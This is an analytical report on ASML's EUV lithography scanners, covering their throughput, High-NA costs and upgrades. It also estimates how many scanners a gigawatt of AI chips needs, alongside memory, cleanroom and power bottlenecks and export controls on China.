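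To reach 220 wafers per hour, ASML had to both increase the source power and shorten the rest of the cycle. By the estimate given earlier, an NXE:3600D spends about 12 seconds of each cycle on exposure and 10 or 11 on everything else. A 500-watt source would cut exposure to about 8.4 seconds, but the machine would print only about 190 wafers per hour if the other steps took as long as before. Printing 220 per hour requires a 16.4-second cycle, which leaves about 8 seconds for those steps.

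The machines reached full speed in stages. The first ones processed 195 wafers per hour, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). ASML demonstrated 220 in its factory in 2024, and at the start of 2025 it was preparing to ship systems at that specification and upgrade those already in the field. According to Dassen, all EUV systems due in the second half of 2026 were to have a 230-wafer configuration.

The NXE:3800F will come next, in small numbers at first. It seems to have replaced the planned NXE:4000F, which ASML's 2023 roadmap showed with 250 wafers per hour and an overlay below 0.8 nm. ASML's annual report for 2024 still listed an NXE:4000 in development, but the 2025 report lists the NXE:3800F instead. An NXE:4200 series is due to follow. In April 2026, ASML (2026) reported that it had demonstrated a 1,000-watt source, which should allow about 330 wafers per hour by 2031.

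### High-NA and the case for waiting

High-NA scanners have a resolution of 8 nm, so they can print some layers in a single exposure where a low-NA machine needs two or three. According to van Gerven (2025), in *ASML ships first high-NA EUV production scanner*, five EXE:5000 research machines were installed before the first EXE:5200B shipped in July 2025. Intel had two, and TSMC, Samsung and a laboratory that ASML runs with Imec had one each.

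The value of a High-NA EXE:5200B depends on how many low-NA exposures it replaces. At €350 million and 175 wafers per hour, it costs €2.0 million per wafer per hour, compared with about €2.15 million for two low-NA exposures and about €3.2 million for three. On purchase price alone, High-NA is slightly cheaper than double patterning and much cheaper than triple patterning. It also saves the etching and coating steps between exposures. For a layer that needs only one low-NA exposure, as on TSMC's N3E, High-NA would nearly double the cost. These comparisons assume that both machines run equally reliably, but ASML acknowledged in July 2026 that High-NA was not yet as mature as low-NA.

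TSMC decided to keep using low-NA scanners for volume production and use High-NA scanners only for research, because it considered the High-NA machines too expensive. It has found other ways to print finer patterns with the scanners it owns. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* describes TSMC as a major user of software that reshapes the mask pattern to correct for optical distortion, which improves the image from 0.33 NA optics.

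Intel was the first chipmaker to use High-NA. In July 2026, ASML announced that Intel was using it on the 18A process to make some of its Core Ultra PC processors. By October, Intel was increasing the number of High-NA layers, and Samsung had announced plans for volume production with High-NA starting in 2028.

TSMC has since changed its position too, and now plans to introduce High-NA in volume production around 2030. It has also asked ASML to help lead an industry group that will develop 12-inch masks for use in the first half of the 2030s. High-NA optics shrink the pattern twice as much in one direction as in the other, so with today's 6-inch masks each exposure covers only half the usual field. Large chips such as AI accelerators may not fit in half a field. A larger mask would restore the full field.

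### Upgrades for scanners already in use

A chipmaker that can't get a new scanner soon enough can pay to speed up an old one. ASML's revenue from service and upgrades rose by 26% to €8.2 billion in 2025. In October 2026, the company expected this revenue to grow by around 50% for the year, which would bring it to about €12 billion. Part of the increase comes from servicing a growing number of machines. Upgrades have sold especially well because many now consist mainly of software. In 2021, ASML found customers reluctant to install hardware upgrades because these took scanners out of production during a chip shortage.

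ASML's biggest recent upgrade programme brought early NXE:3800Es up to full specification, and the company had finished most of it by July 2025. The upgrade raises a scanner's throughput by 13%, from 195 to 220 wafers per hour. For the older NXE:3400B, the 2023 roadmap shows a package that raises throughput by 22%, from 112 to 137 wafers per hour.

NXE:3600D owners can probably buy upgrades too, because ASML described upgrades for all its EUV models on its July 2026 call. The speed gain is less clear. ASML reached 185 wafers per hour, 16% above the original rating, in its factory with a more reflective collector, but it demonstrated this on one machine and may not offer the collector for scanners already in use.

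## How far do EUV scanners limit the supply of AI chips?

Patel estimated in March 2026 that making the chips for one gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin systems takes three and a half EUV scanners working for a year. AI companies measure computing capacity by the power the hardware draws, and a gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Patel expects the supply of scanners to become the main limit on AI computing by 2028 or 2029.

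| | Wafers per gigawatt | EUV passes |
|---|---|---|
| 3nm logic | 55,000 | 1.1 million |
| 5nm logic | 6,000 | about 0.9 million, including memory |
| Memory (DRAM) | 170,000 | included above |
| Total | 231,000 | about 2 million |

The 3nm figure assumes 20 passes per wafer. Patel assumes each scanner exposes 75 wafers per hour and runs 90% of the time, or about 590,000 passes a year. Two million passes then require 3.4 scanners, which Patel rounds up to 3.5. The same scanners can make another gigawatt's worth of chips the following year.

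Patel doesn't break down the 0.9 million passes for 5nm logic and memory, but the figure is plausible. Even at 20 passes per wafer, 5nm logic would need only 0.12 million of them, leaving between four and five passes for each memory wafer. *Estimating EUV Production Wafer Throughput in 2026* (Chen, 2026) lists four EUV layers for one recent generation of SK Hynix's DRAM and five for the next.

The number of 3nm wafers is harder to confirm and may be too high. Patel says AI chips draw about 1 watt per square millimetre. At that density, 55,000 whole wafers would hold enough silicon for 3.9 gigawatts. Factories lose some of this area to faulty chips and at the wafer's edge, and some goes to processors and network chips that probably draw less power for their size. These effects would have to be large to explain why 55,000 wafers supply only one gigawatt, almost four times less. With half as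 many 3nm wafers, a gigawatt would need 1.45 million passes, or about 2.5 scanners.

### What scanners achieve in factories

The hourly rate matters even more. At the NXE:3600D's rated 160 wafers per hour, with the same 90% uptime, a gigawatt would need only 1.6 scanners. In 2023, Maas and colleagues presented data showing how far real factories fell short of that rate.

| | EUV passes per scanner per year | Scanners per gigawatt |
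|---|---|---|
| NXE:3600D at its rated speed, 90% uptime | 1.26 million | 1.6 |
| Best week by any scanner, kept up all year | 1.06 million | 1.9 |
| Patel's assumption | 0.59 million | 3.4 |
| The 51 busiest scanners in 2022 | over 0.5 million | under 4 |
| Average of all scanners shipped, 2022 | about 0.34 million | 5.9 |

The best week was in June 2022, when an NXE:3600D averaged more than 2,900 wafers a day. In February 2022, one had processed more than 3,000 in a single day, or 125 per hour. Both records are below the 3,456 a day that a scanner would process at its rated speed with 90% uptime.

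The average in the last row comes from ASML's running totals, which rose from about 59 million exposed wafers at the end of 2021 to 111 million a year later. *Assessing EUV Wafer Output* (Chen, 2023) uses the same data to estimate 904 wafers per scanner per day in late 2022, or fewer than 40 per hour.

This average understates what a busy production scanner can do. It counts machines from the day they shipped, although installation takes months, and it includes research machines and older models. Leaving out scanners shipped in the previous six months raises the 2022 average to about 410,000 passes. Use also varied widely between machines. The 51 busiest made at least 25.5 million of the year's 52 million passes, an average of at least 500,000 each, while the other hundred or so averaged at most about 260,000. AI chips come from factories running at full capacity, so the busiest machines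 are the better comparison, and Patel's 590,000 is in line with them.

The reason even busy scanners run at half their rated speed is less clear. At 75 wafers per hour, each wafer takes 48 seconds. By the earlier estimate, an NXE:3600D at its rated dose spends about 12 seconds exposing each wafer and 10 or 11 on everything else. A higher dose could explain the whole gap only if it exceeded 90 mJ/cm², three times the rated value. Chen suggests that doses may exceed 100 mJ/cm², but this is conjecture.

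A combination of smaller losses is more likely. Doubling the dose to 60 mJ/cm² raises exposure time to 24 seconds. The light crosses the mask's pellicle twice, so a pellicle that transmits 90% passes 81% overall. If the collector has also lost 5% of its reflectivity, exposure takes about 31 seconds and output falls to about 86 wafers per hour. Test wafers, mask changes and waiting for the next batch could account for the rest. A scanner waiting for wafers is still ready to work, so the wait doesn't count as downtime.

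Patel's 90% uptime is reasonable for a mature scanner. ASML's targets for its newer High-NA machines are 90% at first and 93% in the longer term, according to Bits&Chips' *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year end*.

Chen's 2026 article estimates a lower rate from a purchase order. In March 2026, SK Hynix disclosed an order for EUV scanners worth nearly 12 trillion won, or about $8 billion. Chen interprets this as an order for about 40 NXE:3800Es and assumes that half of them will support an extra 100,000 DRAM wafers a month, each with five EUV layers. Each of those scanners would need to expose 833 wafers a day, or 43 per hour at 80% uptime.

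But at the 2025 average price of €237 million per scanner, the order would buy about 30, not 40. Counting half of those raises the rate to 58 per hour. Both results depend on the guess that half the scanners are for this expansion, and SK Hynix may be buying some for later needs.

### From one gigawatt to 200

Patel extends the calculation to 2030. Chipmakers had 250 to 300 EUV scanners in early 2026, and Patel expects ASML to add about 70 that year, 80 in 2027 and a little over 100 a year by 2030. That would bring the total to about 700 by the end of the decade. At 3.5 scanners per gigawatt, they could make chips for 200 gigawatts of new AI capacity a year. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants to add a gigawatt a week by then, which would use about a quarter of that output.

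The 200 gigawatts is an upper limit, because reaching it would require every scanner to be used for AI. Patel says this won't happen, since phones, computers and other electronics need EUV too. In 2026, AI probably uses between a quarter and a third of EUV capacity. Patel puts new AI capacity that year at 20 to 30 gigawatts. At Rubin's rate, that would take 40 to 60 million passes, out of the about 177 million that 300 scanners can make. This estimate is rough, because many of the accelerators installed in 2026 aren't Rubins.

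The total also includes scanners delivered during 2030, which can't work for the full year. Leaving out the last hundred scanners lowers the ceiling to about 170 gigawatts. Patel also deliberately ignores improvements in scanner speed, which would raise the ceiling. The NXE:3800E is already rated over 40% faster than the NXE:3600D.

ASML's production plans now also exceed Patel's forecast. ASML (2026) announced in July that it would raise low-NA capacity by 30% in 2027 and was investigating another 30% increase for 2028.

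| EUV scanners per year | Patel's forecast, March 2026 | ASML's plans, July 2026 (low-NA only) |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | about 70 | about 65 |
| 2027 | 80 | about 85 |
| 2028 | – | about 110, under study |
| 2030 | a little over 100 | – |

If ASML ships 110 low-NA scanners in both 2028 and 2029, it will have shipped about 675 in time for them to run throughout 2030. If the 370 or so shipped by the end of 2026 each make 590,000 passes a year, and the newer ones run faster in proportion to their ratings, together they could make about 495 million passes that year. That would be enough for almost 250 gigawatts if all the passes went to AI, or about 125 if half did. The calculation assumes that a gigawatt in 2030 needs as many passes as a gigawatt of Rubin, so changes in chip design could change these figures substantially.

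### Why ASML can't simply build more

ASML's view of the shortage changed within three months. In July 2026, chief executive Christophe Fouquet told analysts that ASML had the capacity to meet demand, although customers were still revising their plans. By then ASML had nearly enough low-NA orders to fill 2027, according to Benzinga's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). In October, Fouquet said that planned supply for 2027 and 2028 "will not fully meet the demand of our customers". Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) adds that ASML is looking for ways to exceed the 30% increase for 2028, and that some customers have asked about orders for 2029 and 2030.

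This suggests that scanners could become a limit about a year earlier than Patel expected, but ASML didn't say how large the shortfall would be, and buyers in a shortage sometimes order more than they need.

ASML is adding more capacity than the number of machines suggests. Dassen said in July that delivering 30% more scanners in 2027 would add about 45% more wafer capacity than the 2026 deliveries, because more of them would be the faster models. Upgrades to scanners already in factories add further capacity.

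The main obstacle to building more scanners is that a few specialised suppliers make the most important parts in small numbers. ASML's subsidiary Cymer builds the light source in San Diego, the stage that moves the mask comes from Connecticut, and Zeiss makes the optics in Germany. Each scanner has ten mirrors, not counting the collector, so 65 scanners a year need only 650 mirrors. A supplier can't make so few parts, each to near-atomic accuracy, on an ordinary mass-production line. Money is a smaller obstacle. Patel puts the cost of three and a half scanners at $1.2 billion and that of the gigawatt data centre they supply at about $50 billion, so AI companies could pay much more for scanners without greatly changing the total bill.

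Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss work on these optics, and training more takes a long time. Assembly is slow too. ASML builds and tests each scanner in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer on several planes, then rebuilds and tests it again.

Suppliers have also been cautious about expanding because they remember earlier slumps in the chip industry. Patel argues that each company in the chain plans for a little less demand than its customer does, so the firms furthest from the AI companies expand the least.

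ASML's past plans show that demand has also limited output. In 2023, according to Maas and colleagues, ASML planned to ship 90 low-NA scanners a year by 2025 or 2026, but actual output has been far lower. Preparing for the higher figure may have left spare cleanroom space, since Fouquet said in July that both 30% increases would fit into ASML's existing cleanrooms. For later growth, ASML began building a second large campus in Eindhoven on 8 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026).

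### Memory, cleanrooms, packaging and power

Other shortages are limiting the supply of AI chips before scanners do. Patel considers cleanroom space the biggest bottleneck of 2026 and 2027, for both logic and memory. A chip factory takes two to three years to build, while Amazon has built data centres in as little as eight months. Until the factories are ready, chipmakers have nowhere to put more scanners.

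The shortage is especially severe in memory. Prices were low for years, and memory makers lost money in 2023, so they stopped building factories. Patel expects little new factory space before late 2027 or 2028. Patel estimates that the price of DRAM had tripled by March 2026 and that memory accounted for about 30% of the largest technology companies' capital spending that year.

Memory makers can shift production from phones and computers to AI, but the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in accelerators needs about four times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM. Switching accelerators to ordinary DRAM would save wafers but leave the processors waiting for data. One HBM stack delivers about 2.5 terabytes per second, while ordinary DRAM along the same length of chip edge delivers at most 0.13.

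ASML's sales forecast supports Patel's account of memory. According to Benzinga's transcript, ASML expected its system sales to memory makers to grow by more than 75% in 2026, compared with just over 25% for advanced logic. Fouquet said that shortages were pushing up DRAM prices and that customers planned several very large factories.

These factories will need EUV scanners too. Memory accounts for about 40% of the EUV passes in Patel's gigawatt, so relieving the memory shortage will increase the demand for scanners. 3D DRAM, a later design that stacks memory cells vertically, could store many more bits per EUV pass, but Patel doesn't expect it before the end of the decade.

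Packaging, the step that joins processors and memory in one unit, was the main bottleneck a few years ago. Patel thinks packaging is unlikely to be the long-term limit, because it is much simpler than making chips and companies can expand it faster.

Elon Musk, by contrast, argues that power will limit data centres on Earth because gas turbines are in short supply and permits are hard to get, and he wants to put data centres in orbit. In the March interview, the host, Dwarkesh Patel, cited Musk's point that the wait for some turbine blades runs past 2030.

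Dylan Patel replied that data centres can get power from ship engines, fuel cells, batteries and many other sources, even inefficient ones. Doubling the price of power would raise the cost of running an Nvidia H100, an older accelerator, only from about $1.40 to $1.50 an hour. He accepted that a shortage of electricians and other skilled workers is a serious constraint. Data centres in orbit would need the same scarce chips.

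### Export controls and China

Because ASML is the only supplier of EUV scanners, a government that controls its exports can keep other countries from making the most advanced chips in volume. ASML has never sold an EUV system to China. The EU's dual-use regulation of 2021 requires an export licence for any scanner that uses light with a wavelength below 193 nm, which the Dutch government grants or refuses. The rule follows a list agreed by the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which about 40 states coordinate export controls. In 2019, under pressure from the United States, the Dutch government let the licence lapse for an EUV scanner that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC had reportedly ordered. Since September 2023, a separate Dutch regulation has required licences for ASML's more advanced deep ultraviolet scanners, and the government extended it to older models in 2024.

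China is trying to build its own EUV scanner. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. Patel expects China to have working machines by 2030 but not to make many of them. ASML took five to seven years to get from a working machine to mass production.

Without EUV, Chinese chipmakers produce 7nm chips by splitting the pattern of each fine layer across several exposures on deep ultraviolet scanners. This takes more steps, and each chip has fewer transistors. Huawei partly makes up for the lower transistor count by joining two chips in one package for its Ascend accelerators, though Nvidia does the same with more advanced chips.

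Patel says all of China's 7nm and 14nm production still uses ASML's deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, and ASML expected China to provide about 20% of its total sales in 2026. Patel is confident that China will make DUV machines without foreign parts by 2030. He estimates that it will make about 100 a year, compared with the several hundred ASML already makes, but he calls his estimate "a shot in the dark".
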